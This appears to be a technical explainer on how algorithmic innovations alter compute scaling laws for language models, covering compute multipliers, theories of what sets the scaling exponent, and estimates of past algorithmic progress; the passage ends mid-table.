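# Algorithmic innovations that change how AI performance scales with compute, and how they are found and validated

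## Two ways an algorithm can improve a scaling law

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. Training software shows the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error slightly. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers have improved their models partly by using more arithmetic and partly by using it more efficiently, through new network designs, better training procedures and better data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the gains from better algorithms and data "software progress" and measures them by how much less arithmetic is needed to reach a given capability.

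Some new methods reduce the computation needed for training by the same fraction at every scale, so a change that halves it for a small experiment also halves it for the largest model. Other methods reduce it by a larger fraction as training runs grow. On a graph of performance against computation, Epoch AI draws the constant reduction as a parallel shift of the curve and the growing reduction as a steeper slope.

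Researchers do not yet know how much past progress came from steeper slopes, or whether small experiments are enough to find and confirm methods that produce them. Both questions affect forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. If the large compute savings appear only as training runs keep growing, progress would be much slower than it has been once the stock of chips is fixed. If researchers can recognise the best methods only by testing them near full size, finding those methods would also take longer.

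### Loss, compute and the best achievable curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A standard language model with N parameters trained on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP, because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6×10^23 FLOP.

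Loss measures a model's average prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one fifth would have a loss of ln 5, or about 1.6. Lower is better, but even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss, written E, estimates the entropy of the data, meaning its inherent unpredictability. The reducible loss is everything above E, and estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

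A given compute budget does not settle the loss, since the developer can spend it on a bigger model or on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q, with E = 1.69, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28

The A term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the B term is the loss added by having finite data. For each compute budget, some split between model size and data gives the lowest loss, and these lowest losses make up the compute-optimal frontier.

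The shape of the frontier follows from a short calculation. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when p·A/N^p equals q·B/D^q. The two penalties therefore keep a fixed proportion to each other as the budget grows. Since N times D must equal C/6, that is possible only if N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and D as C^(p/(p+q)), and then both penalties fall as C^(−pq/(p+q)). Adding them together gives the scaling law in its simplest form:

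L(C) = E + a·C^(−α), where α = pq/(p+q)

The scaling exponent is α, and ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). The values of Hoffmann and colleagues give an α of 0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the reducible loss. The exponent varies with the data and the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens). In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.093 to small Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. At an exponent near 0.10, a tenfold increase removes about 21 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues write that future training methods "should endeavor to increase these coefficients", meaning p and q. Raising either one raises α, which steepens the frontier.

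### The compute multiplier

Suppose an old method follows the law E + a·C^(−α) and a new one follows E + b·C^(−β), with the same E. The compute multiplier f is the number of times more compute the old method needs to match the new one; many authors call it the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of the old method's budget: the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new method with compute C/f(C). When the two losses are equal, E cancels out and leaves

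a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α. Taking the β-th root of both sides and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

When the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is the same at every scale. Such a method is called a scale-invariant innovation. It can still save a lot of compute, because the root in the formula turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute. At an exponent of 0.10, cutting the coefficient a by 10 per cent reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2.9 at every scale.

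When β is greater than α, the power of C is positive, so the multiplier f grows without limit as C increases. When β is smaller than α, f shrinks, and a method that looks good in small tests will do harm in a large enough run. Any method whose multiplier changes with scale is called a scale-dependent innovation.

Even a small difference between α and β is enough to matter. If α = 0.10 and β = 0.11, then 1 − α/β is 1/11, and the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^(1/11), about 1.23, for every tenfold increase in compute. It grows by a factor of about 5.3 between 10^18 FLOP, a modest experiment, and 10^26 FLOP, the scale of a frontier model. The multiplier's starting level depends on the coefficients a and b, so the steeper method can start behind. The table shows one method that ties with the old one at 10^18 FLOP and another that at first needs twice the compute.

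| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier, if level at 10^18 | Multiplier, if 0.5 at 10^18 | Reducible loss of the method that starts at 0.5, against the old method at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 8% higher |
| 10^20 | 1.5 | 0.76 | 3% higher |
| 10^22 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2% lower |
| 10^24 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6% lower |
| 10^26 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 10% lower |

The method that starts at 0.5 matches the old one near 2×10^21 FLOP. Below that budget the old method does better in every head-to-head test, but at 10^26 FLOP the new one is 2.7 times as compute-efficient. The gap of 0.01 between their exponents is modest. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language modelling before the Transformer, and 0.093 for the Transformer.

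(The growth rate depends a little on whose compute one counts. Against the new method's budget instead of the old one's, the same pair of exponents gives 1.26 per tenfold increase.)

A multiplier of this kind rises whenever compute budgets do and stops rising if they are held constant. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the multiplier in the example grows about 14 per cent a year, and an observer who compared each year's best model with the old method would record steady algorithmic progress even if nobody had any new ideas.

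### Rising multipliers without a steeper exponent

Multipliers can also change with scale when both exponents stay the same. The simplest cause is a fixed amount of extra compute. Suppose a method needs half the old compute plus a constant 10^19 FLOP of preparation. Its multiplier is 0.67 when the old method uses 10^19 FLOP, 1.7 at 10^20 and 1.96 at 10^21, and it never passes 2. Somebody who tested it only between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would see a steep rise and might extrapolate to a gain at the frontier far larger than the true factor of about two.

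A historical case is less clear-cut. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, advised developers to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, they were to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two rules share the same network and the same loss formula, including p and q, and differ only in how they split compute between model size and text.

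Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues was correct and calculated how much a developer would lose by following Kaplan's rule. Their expression gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.0 at 10^19, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A difference between two exponents could not make the multiplier fall and then rise. It does so because, under Kaplan's rule, the ratio between the model penalty and the data penalty changes with compute, so the loss is a sum of two power laws that fall at different speeds. Only from roughly 10^23 FLOP, where the shortage of data dominates the loss, does the multiplier approximately follow a single power law, rising about as C^0.51. The calculation depends on the fitted formula holding far outside the range of the data used to fit it, and it does not show which developers actually followed Kaplan's rule.

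Even for a single method, the fitted exponent can depend on the range of compute budgets over which it is measured. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) studies a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and finds that the exponent falls from 0.440 to 0.413 when it is fitted at larger budgets instead of small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a similar bend in real language models, where straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their frontier points have different slopes.

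Miscounting parameters can also bend the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examines the effect of miscounting them by a constant c, for instance by leaving out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. A term in (N + c)^(−α) is not a straight line on logarithmic axes, because its local slope, α·N/(N + c), changes with N. Fitting a single exponent then gives a value above the true one when c is positive and below it when c is negative. A measured difference between two exponents therefore shows only that their local slopes differ, and separate evidence is needed to tell whether the difference persists at larger scales.

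### A lower floor

So far both methods have had the same irreducible loss, E. If the new method lowers E, it can reach losses below the old method's E with a finite budget. The old method improves ever more slowly as it approaches its own E and cannot reach those lower losses with any amount of compute, so the multiplier there is undefined, or informally infinite. Gundlach and colleagues list this among the edge cases of their definition.

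Such a method has little effect at small scale. If a method has the same coefficient and exponent as the frontier of Hoffmann and colleagues but a floor lower by 0.02, its multiplier is 1.07 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^24 and 3.0 at 10^26. The reducible loss is about 1.85 in the smallest run, so a reduction of 0.02 makes little difference there, but by 10^26 FLOP the reducible loss has fallen to about 0.11.

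For a given text, tokenizer and amount of context, the floor E is a property of the data, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant across models. An algorithm may still lower the floor by letting a model use more context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the fact that knowing more of the preceding text never makes the next token less predictable, and hypothesizes that the remaining uncertainty falls as a power law in the number of preceding tokens, towards a final limit. If that is right, a method that lets a model use ten thousand preceding tokens instead of a hundred lowers the floor.

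Researchers infer E from how the curve flattens rather than observing it directly, and they often use the same value for every method they compare. When they do, a method that lowers E will appear to have a steeper exponent instead.

### Finding an idea, confirming it, measuring its exponent

Discovery means having the idea and getting it to run. Validation means showing that the multiplier exceeds 1 at the scale where a developer wants to use the method. Measurement means estimating the exponent, or the growth of the multiplier, well enough to predict results at compute budgets that nobody has tried. People debating whether progress needs large experiments often fail to distinguish these three tasks, which can differ by many orders of magnitude in the compute they require.

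A researcher could think of the method whose multiplier starts at 0.5 and implement it on a single machine, but validating it by direct comparison would fail at every budget below 2×10^21 FLOP, so a laboratory that screened ideas at 10^20 FLOP would discard it. Comparisons at both 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP would show the multiplier rising from 0.50 to 0.76, and a researcher willing to extrapolate from those two points could forecast when it would pass 1. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, states that a method known to be scale-invariant needs a test at only one scale, while a scale-dependent one needs tests at many. Researchers seldom know beforehand which kind they have.

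Small differences in exponent are hard to detect. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.11, the ratio between the two reducible losses changes by only 2.3 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. On the frontier of Hoffmann and colleagues, that is about 0.02 in loss at 10^20 FLOP. Poor tuning can hide a difference of this size. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) gave a modified Transformer the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) that suited the standard one. This raised the loss by 0.008 at one model size and, across sizes, eliminated the exponent gain that the modified network showed when they tuned it properly.

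One of Chen and colleagues' methods adds layers to the network partway through training. Its multiplier rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20, which by the formula above corresponds to an exponent about 4 per cent higher than the standard Transformer's. They then used the method to train one model with eight times the largest compute in their fits, and its loss was slightly below the predicted curve. This is good evidence that the new method's law holds a little beyond the fitted range. However, the advantage of 1.8 times that they report at this size comes from the two fitted laws, so it still depends on an extrapolation for the standard Transformer.

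Ideas can also look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that this happens with many innovations. Its other example of an idea whose value depends on scale is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone could have thought of it when models were small, and perhaps did, but testing it on a model as weak as GPT-2 would plausibly have been a waste of time.

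Forethought argues that larger budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to discover, because at a large enough scale even a clumsy implementation beats a carefully tuned baseline. That argument is mostly about validation. It explains why a good idea is easy to recognize in a large run once somebody has tried it, but it explains less about where the idea comes from.

### What loss leaves out

The definition of the multiplier works for any measure of performance, but most researchers choose loss because it is smooth and takes little compute to measure. Losses are comparable only on the same text with the same tokenizer, so improvements in training data, possibly one of the largest sources of progress, are awkward to express as a multiplier based on loss. Loss per FLOP also doesn't capture techniques that make training more stable or finish the same arithmetic in less time, though Gundlach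 and colleagues point out that developers value both.

The link between loss and usefulness is also looser than the formula suggests. Henighan and colleagues trained image models until the loss had nearly reached its floor, then retrained them to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with model size, following its own smooth power law. The last small reductions in loss evidently mattered, although someone looking only at the loss curve would have concluded that further scale was nearly worthless. Loss and test scores agreed more closely in Chen and colleagues' language models. Their grown models did slightly better on downstream tasks than standard models with equal loss, so the loss comparison, if anything, understated the method's benefit.

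Benchmark scores can also be misleading, because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it much better at anything else.

The widest gap concerns what happens after a model has learned to predict text. Developers now train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and let them reason at length before replying. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though these models need much more computation each time somebody uses them. The pretraining loss reflects none of this. Forethought considers it likely that reinforcement learning is strongly scale-dependent, but knows of no work that gives a clean function from compute to multiplier like the one for pretraining.

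## What theory says sets the exponent

Theorists have concentrated on the pretraining loss, and they disagree about what sets its exponent. Most trace it to the statistics of the training data. If they are right, a better network design is a scale-invariant innovation, because it mainly lowers the coefficient. A more recent proposal traces the exponent to mechanisms that almost all current language models share. Other researchers have built simplified models in which changing only the training method changes the exponent.

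### Skills that follow a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a language model learns many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. Each quantum is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Frequency of use follows a power law, in which the probability that predicting a randomly chosen token requires the kth most used quantum is proportional to k^(−(1+z)), for some positive z.

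If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the tokens that need it, a network with only the first n quanta has an excess loss proportional to the sum of k^(−(1+z)) over every k above n, which is proportional to n^(−z). If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, so the size exponent p equals z. For data, the network needs some minimum number of examples of each quantum. The number of examples of the nth quantum is proportional to D·n^(−(1+z)), so the number of quanta that reach the minimum grows as D^(1/(1+z)) and the data exponent q is z/(1+z). Putting p and q into the formula for the compute-optimal frontier gives α = z/(z+2).

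On this account, a design that stored each quantum in half as many parameters would be a scale-invariant innovation, because it would perform like a network twice its size at every scale. Raising α would require a larger z, which is a property of the text.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow a power law with z = 0.4. Solving each puzzle means determining whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly, with roughly the predicted exponents. The pattern was less clear in language. In the Pythia models, a public family of Transformers, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so predicting one token seems to draw on many quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024)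 describes a more general model in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. The quantization model appears to be a limiting case of this model.

The assumption about training time is more doubtful. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the resulting exponent for training steps is usually too low, and proposes a variant for adaptive optimizers. (An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, and an adaptive one adjusts the size of those changes during training.) In this variant, the nth quantum takes a time proportional to n, so q rises to z and α to z/2. With Hoffmann and colleagues' size exponent of 0.34 as z, α rises from 0.145 to 0.17. A change of optimizer could therefore steepen the curve even if the power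 law in the data were the only reason the curve is a power law.

### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, use geometry instead. A picture has thousands of pixels, but realistic pictures vary in far fewer independent ways. The number of those ways is the intrinsic dimension d. Suppose a network with N parameters divides the space of inputs into about N regions and fits a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions requires 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line fit is proportional to the width squared, and the loss is proportional to the error squared, so the exponent p is about 4/d.

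*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data, because the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If p and q are both 4/d, then α is 2/d, and Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.154 would correspond to a dimension of 13.

Bahri and colleagues call this scaling resolution-limited, in contrast to variance-limited scaling, where the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 in either the width of a deep network or the amount of data, whatever the data or architecture. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that the two occur together, with the resolution-limited exponent for the resource in short supply and an exponent of 1 for the plentiful one. An experimenter who scales up the plentiful resource will therefore measure an exponent that can't be used to judge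 the method being tested.

The experimental support is mixed. When Bahri and colleagues merged image labels into broader classes, the exponents stayed the same, but adding noise or switching to another dataset changed them considerably. The exponents closely followed the dimension in artificial tasks where the researchers controlled it, but they found the relationship "less clear" on standard image datasets.

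Architecture may also affect the exponent. Bahri and colleagues define d through the representations that trained networks form, so a network with the right knowledge built in might have fewer dimensions to cover. In *Coupled Scaling*, a single-author preprint that surveys this literature, Wang (2026) cites two apparent examples. Networks that predict the forces between atoms have different exponents when their designers build in the symmetries of the problem. On artificial languages with a nested structure, convolutional networks, whose layout matches the nesting, scale faster than Transformers. Web text has no known structure of this kind to copy, which may be why comparable cases in language modelling are hard to find.

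### Choosing the data

If the data determine the exponent, the obvious way to improve it is to change the data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) argue that power laws arise partly because most new examples repeat what the model already knows, and that discarding these redundant examples could make error fall faster than a power law.

Their theory concerns the perceptron, the simplest linear classifier. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" learns from the labels. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to their number. Sorscher and colleagues then rank the examples by distance from the boundary between the two labels and keep only the closest, which are the hardest. If the student always keeps the same fraction, say a fifth, its error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the old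 power law. If the fraction shrinks as the initial pool grows, the error falls at least exponentially in the number of examples kept. (When the pool is small, keeping the easiest examples works better.)

If data selection made the data term fall exponentially, q would be effectively unlimited, and the compute exponent, α = pq/(p+q), would approach p. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, perfect data selection would raise α from 0.154 to about 0.34, and the multiplier would grow roughly 3.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. No other proposal in this literature has as large a potential gain. This gain is an upper limit, because the model would still need more parameters, and the estimate assumes that selection does not change p and requires no compute.

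The exponential result is for a perceptron, which is far simpler than a language model, and it relies on ranking examples by the teacher's true boundary, which nobody has in practice. Sorscher and colleagues found faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers, but when they compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most performed poorly and the best needed a lot of computation. They developed a method that did about as well as the best with less computation. A more basic objection, from *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), is that methods which score each example and keep the top scorers fail when they retain 30 per cent of the data or less. Sorscher and colleagues' improvement depends on pruning that heavily, since the fraction retained has to keep shrinking. The pool of examples to choose from also has to grow faster than the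 training set, which is difficult for developers who already use much of the available text.

### A universal exponent of one sixth

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the loss can follow power laws without power laws in the data. They split the reducible loss into three parts.

One part of the loss comes from unfinished training. A language model's last operation, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. The next token in a text is often nearly certain, and as the model's probabilities approach certainty, the corrections it receives weaken. Liu and Gore argue that this makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Another part comes from limited width, the number of values the network uses to represent each token. Models represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so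 the concepts interfere with one another, and the resulting error falls as 1/width. The last part comes from limited depth. Liu and Gore interpret the evidence as showing that successive layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out and the loss falls as 1/depth.

With m for width and h for depth, and with training time proportional to the number of tokens, the loss is

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_h/h

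A Transformer has about 12m²h parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the lowest loss comes from keeping width and depth in a constant ratio. Then N grows as m³, both terms fall as N^(−1/3), and p is 1/3. Since q is also 1/3, the frontier formula gives

α = (1/3 × 1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6

At this exponent, ten times more compute removes about 32 per cent of the reducible loss.

Improvements would then act on the coefficients, which can still save a lot of compute. The formulas imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to c_D³·c_m²·c_h. At any scale, halving the depth coefficient halves the compute, halving the width coefficient cuts it to a quarter, and halving the data coefficient cuts it to an eighth. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped networks (which reuse the same layers several times) to change only the coefficients, provided the underlying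 mechanisms stay the same.

A steeper curve would require changing one of the mechanisms. Liu and Gore's analysis suggests one way to do this. If layers acted as successive steps of one smooth transformation, the depth error would fall as 1/h³ instead of 1/h. Repeating the derivation with that term gives p = 3/7 and α = 3/16, or 0.188. The multiplier over today's networks would grow by a factor of 1.29 per tenfold increase in compute. Nobody is known to have built such a language model, and the calculation assumes that the other two terms stay the same.

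Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models. They mostly fixed the exponents at the theoretical values, then let them vary as a check.

| Models | Data used | Exponents when free to vary | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 13 checkpoints each from 8 models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Training time: 0.31 to 0.37 in the four models checked | 1/3 |
| Chinchilla | 235 reconstructed runs, after dropping the 10 with the least data | Width 0.87 ± 0.06; depth 0.97 ± 0.20; data 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1; 1; 1/3 |
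| Farseer | 324 runs, after dropping the 80 with the highest loss | Size 0.30 ± 0.01; data 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1/3; 1/3 |

The time and data exponents agree well with the theory. The width and size exponents are two or three standard errors below its predictions, and Liu and Gore concede that Pythia alone provides little evidence about width and depth. They excluded runs whose models they judged to have trained too little to follow the asymptotic law. This is reasonable, but it limits the test to the region where they expect the theory to hold.

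The evidence for an exponent of one sixth is weaker than the near-perfect fit suggests. For Chinchilla, it rests on seven points along the frontier, with the floor E free to vary. Liu and Gore's curve has a floor of 1.76, but a curve with an exponent of 0.154 and a floor of 1.70 stays within about 0.01 of theirs between 3×10^18 and 5×10^21 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues reported almost exactly that exponent and floor.

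Liu and Gore call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification. They mention preliminary evidence of other universality classes and hope that studying this one will show how to leave it. They also suggest that their account could be reconciled with the data-based ones, whose exponents may hold early in training, before the model's probabilities become sharply peaked. The calculation from language statistics cited earlier predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which fits early training better than late. If that is right, the exponent measured in very short training runs differs from the one that governs long runs.

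### When the way of learning changes the exponent

A very wide network can learn by reweighting its internal features while barely changing them. Theorists call this lazy learning and can solve it exactly. Practical networks also change the features. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that networks that learned features had "substantially different" compute-optimal exponents from those of a solvable model with frozen features.

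Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan explain part of the difference in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). Let r be the exponent for a lazy network, whose loss falls as t^(−r) after t steps. They call a task hard if r is below 1, which seems to be the usual case for real data. On a hard task, the adjustable features keep growing during training, which speeds up the learning of everything still unlearned. If the feature-learning network's loss falls as t^(−x), this growth has the same effect as training for t^(2−x) steps instead of t. A lazy network trained for that long would have a loss that scales as t^(−r(2−x)). Both expressions describe the same loss, so x = r(2−x), which gives x = 2r/(1+r).

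Feature learning nearly doubles the training-time exponent on a very hard task, for example from r = 0.1 to x = 0.18. On easy tasks the features stop growing and only the coefficient improves. The compute exponent α improves less than the training-time exponent because feature learning leaves the size exponent p unchanged. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.1, α rises from 0.067 to 0.095, which is still enough for the multiplier to double with every tenfold increase in compute.

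The theory describes a two-layer linear network trained with squared error and plain gradient descent, but it also predicted the exponents of deeper nonlinear networks that learned simple mathematical functions or learned to recognise handwritten digits. On small photographs, its predictions held at first, but the loss later fell faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues also changed the exponent for a fixed target by changing the network's activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. Language models already learn features, so they presumably already have most of the gain from feature learning. The theory shows that changing how a network learns can steepen the curve, but it doesn't identify another change that would do so.

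Their theory predicts that if one architecture has a higher exponent than another with frozen features, it will also have the higher exponent with learned features. Researchers could then rank designs using calculations on frozen features, which take little compute. Bordelon and colleagues say that this needs more testing.

Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, vary the optimizer instead. Ordinary gradient descent learns quickly in the directions where the data vary most and slowly in the others. A preconditioned optimizer rescales its updates to even out these speeds, and the natural gradient evens them out completely. Ramani and Jain trained the output weights of networks whose other weights were random and fixed, with between 25 and 5,000 adjustable parameters. For data whose variance falls off about as steeply as they estimate for natural language,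 the loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.314 under the natural gradient and 0.118 under gradient descent. Their stand-in for AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, reached 0.163.

These exponents are for model size, not compute, and they depend on the number of training steps. Every iterative optimizer ran for 2,000 steps, while the natural gradient went directly to the solution. At 5,000 parameters, gradient descent still had a loss about 86 per cent above the best attainable. Because the problem is a linear regression, gradient descent would reach nearly the same solution as the natural gradient if it ran for enough steps, and the difference between the exponents would vanish. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that part of the advantage comes from the limited number of steps. They measured how much a slow optimizer falls behind on larger problems when its step count stays the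 same, and a developer who trains larger models for longer may see much less of this effect. They found no benefit from an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update, although *Physics of Skill Learning* classes such optimizers among those that speed up learning. Ramani and Jain's fits for that optimizer were too noisy to settle the disagreement.

Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, give firmer evidence that an optimizer can change an exponent, because they derive the change mathematically and also observe it on text. Momentum adds a running average of past updates to the current one. They show that standard momentum, which uses a fixed averaging time, acts like a higher learning rate and leaves every exponent unchanged. Their version lengthens the averaging time as training goes on and scales the average's influence according to model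 size or elapsed time.

In one regression model, when the jth direction in the data has a typical size of 1/j, a model with d parameters needs on the order of d² steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to reach its lowest loss. Momentum scaled to the model's size needs on the order of d^1.5 steps, and the best version, which adapts over time, needs d^1.33. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 100, 32 or 22 times as many steps, respectively. Momentum scaled to the model's size shows no advantage until the number of steps is comparable to the number of parameters, so a short test would miss it.

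Ferbach and colleagues then trained two-layer LSTMs on web text. Adapted momentum gave a higher compute exponent than SGD over a range of settings, but training became unstable beyond one end of that range. This evidence is limited because the networks were small and of an old type, and plain SGD is a weak baseline. In the regression model, Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, appeared to have the same exponent as SGD. It is not yet known whether adapted momentum improves the exponent when combined with Adam, or whether language data meet the condition that the proof requires.

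### Which observations would decide between them

| Account | Compute exponent | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | z/(z+2) | Size and data exponents that don't satisfy q = p/(1+p) |
| Sharma and Kaplan | About 2/d | Exponents that don't follow the measured dimension of the data |
| Liu and Gore | 1/6 | A change of text, optimizer or ordinary design that moves the exponent in long, well-tuned runs |
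| Bordelon and colleagues | Depends on the task's difficulty | Feature learning that steepens the curve on an easy task |
| Ramani and Jain | Not derived; larger size exponent with preconditioning | An equally large advantage on data that vary equally in all directions |
| Ferbach and colleagues | Depends on the data and the momentum schedule | No gain over SGD in data that meet the proof's condition |

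In the original quantization model, the Farseer size exponent of 0.30 implies a data exponent of 0.23, but Liu and Gore measured 0.349. The variant for adaptive optimizers sets the two exponents equal, so it predicts 0.30, which is closer. The growing networks of Chen and colleagues appear to be a counterexample to universality. The evidence on Muon, a preconditioned optimizer now used for language models, is mixed.

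The cleanest test would change only the training text. The data-based accounts predict that the exponent would change, while Liu and Gore predict that only the coefficients would. Bahri and colleagues saw exponents change with the data, but in image models. Wang proposes testing two learning systems on the same two tasks. If the data alone set the exponent, the two systems' curves will be equally steep on each task. If the match between system and data matters, the system with the steeper curve on one task may have the shallower curve on the other.

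Researchers already disagree about the exponents of the same models, and any such test has to account for this. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28, while a later team that reconstructed their runs obtained 0.37. If p stays at 0.34, that difference moves α from 0.154 to 0.18, a larger change than many proposed innovations produce.

Studies disagree partly because they use different tokenizers. Longer tokens raise the loss per token and reduce the number of tokens in a text, but these are changes of unit, which rescale E and the coefficients without changing the exponents. A new tokenizer also changes which predictions the model has to make, and according to the data-based accounts, that can change the exponent.

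The value of E, the loss floor, probably matters most. Michaud and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.083 for model size to the Pythia models, whereas Liu and Gore's theory gives 1/3. The two teams used different test text, but Liu and Gore also subtracted a floor before measuring the slope. If only a quarter of the loss is reducible, fitting the whole loss makes a true exponent of 1/3 look like 0.083. Liu and Gore's Chinchilla curve shows the same sensitivity in compute. Over those runs' budgets, its average slope is 0.167 with their floor of 1.76, 0.152 with Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, and 0.051 with no floor.

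## What records of past models can show

Researchers have also used records of past models to estimate algorithmic progress. They collect models with a known release date, training compute and some measure of performance, estimate how much of the improvement came from growing compute, and credit the rest to algorithms. Most conclude that algorithmic progress has been fast. But compute budgets grew throughout the period, so it is hard to tell whether the gains came from a steady supply of new methods or from a few methods whose compute savings increased with scale.

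### Half the compute every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts. For 231 of them they found everything the analysis needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, left out the floor E, and added time:

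L = A/(N·e^(ut))^p + B/(D·e^(vt))^q

Here t is the publication date in years. A later model counts as if it had more parameters and data than it has, and u and v are the yearly rates at which those advantages grow.

Fitting the formula gives p = 0.068, pu = 0.004, q = 0.040 and qv = 0.036. Dividing pu by p and qv by q gives the rates, with u about 0.06 and v 0.90. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two rates add up to 0.96, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year, which means it halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over resampled versions of the dataset, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

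At about this pace, better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues note that they saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warn that recent methods may bring little or no benefit in models much smaller than today's.

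### A weak test for changing exponents

With fixed exponents, the formula can only represent progress that is scale-invariant. To test this assumption, Ho and colleagues fitted versions in which the exponents change over time or differ between Transformers and older networks. They compared the versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and predicting the omitted model's loss.

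| Version | Lowest prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|
| Steady gains, fixed exponents (the one they chose) | 0.0486 |
| Steady gains and drifting exponents | 0.0486 |
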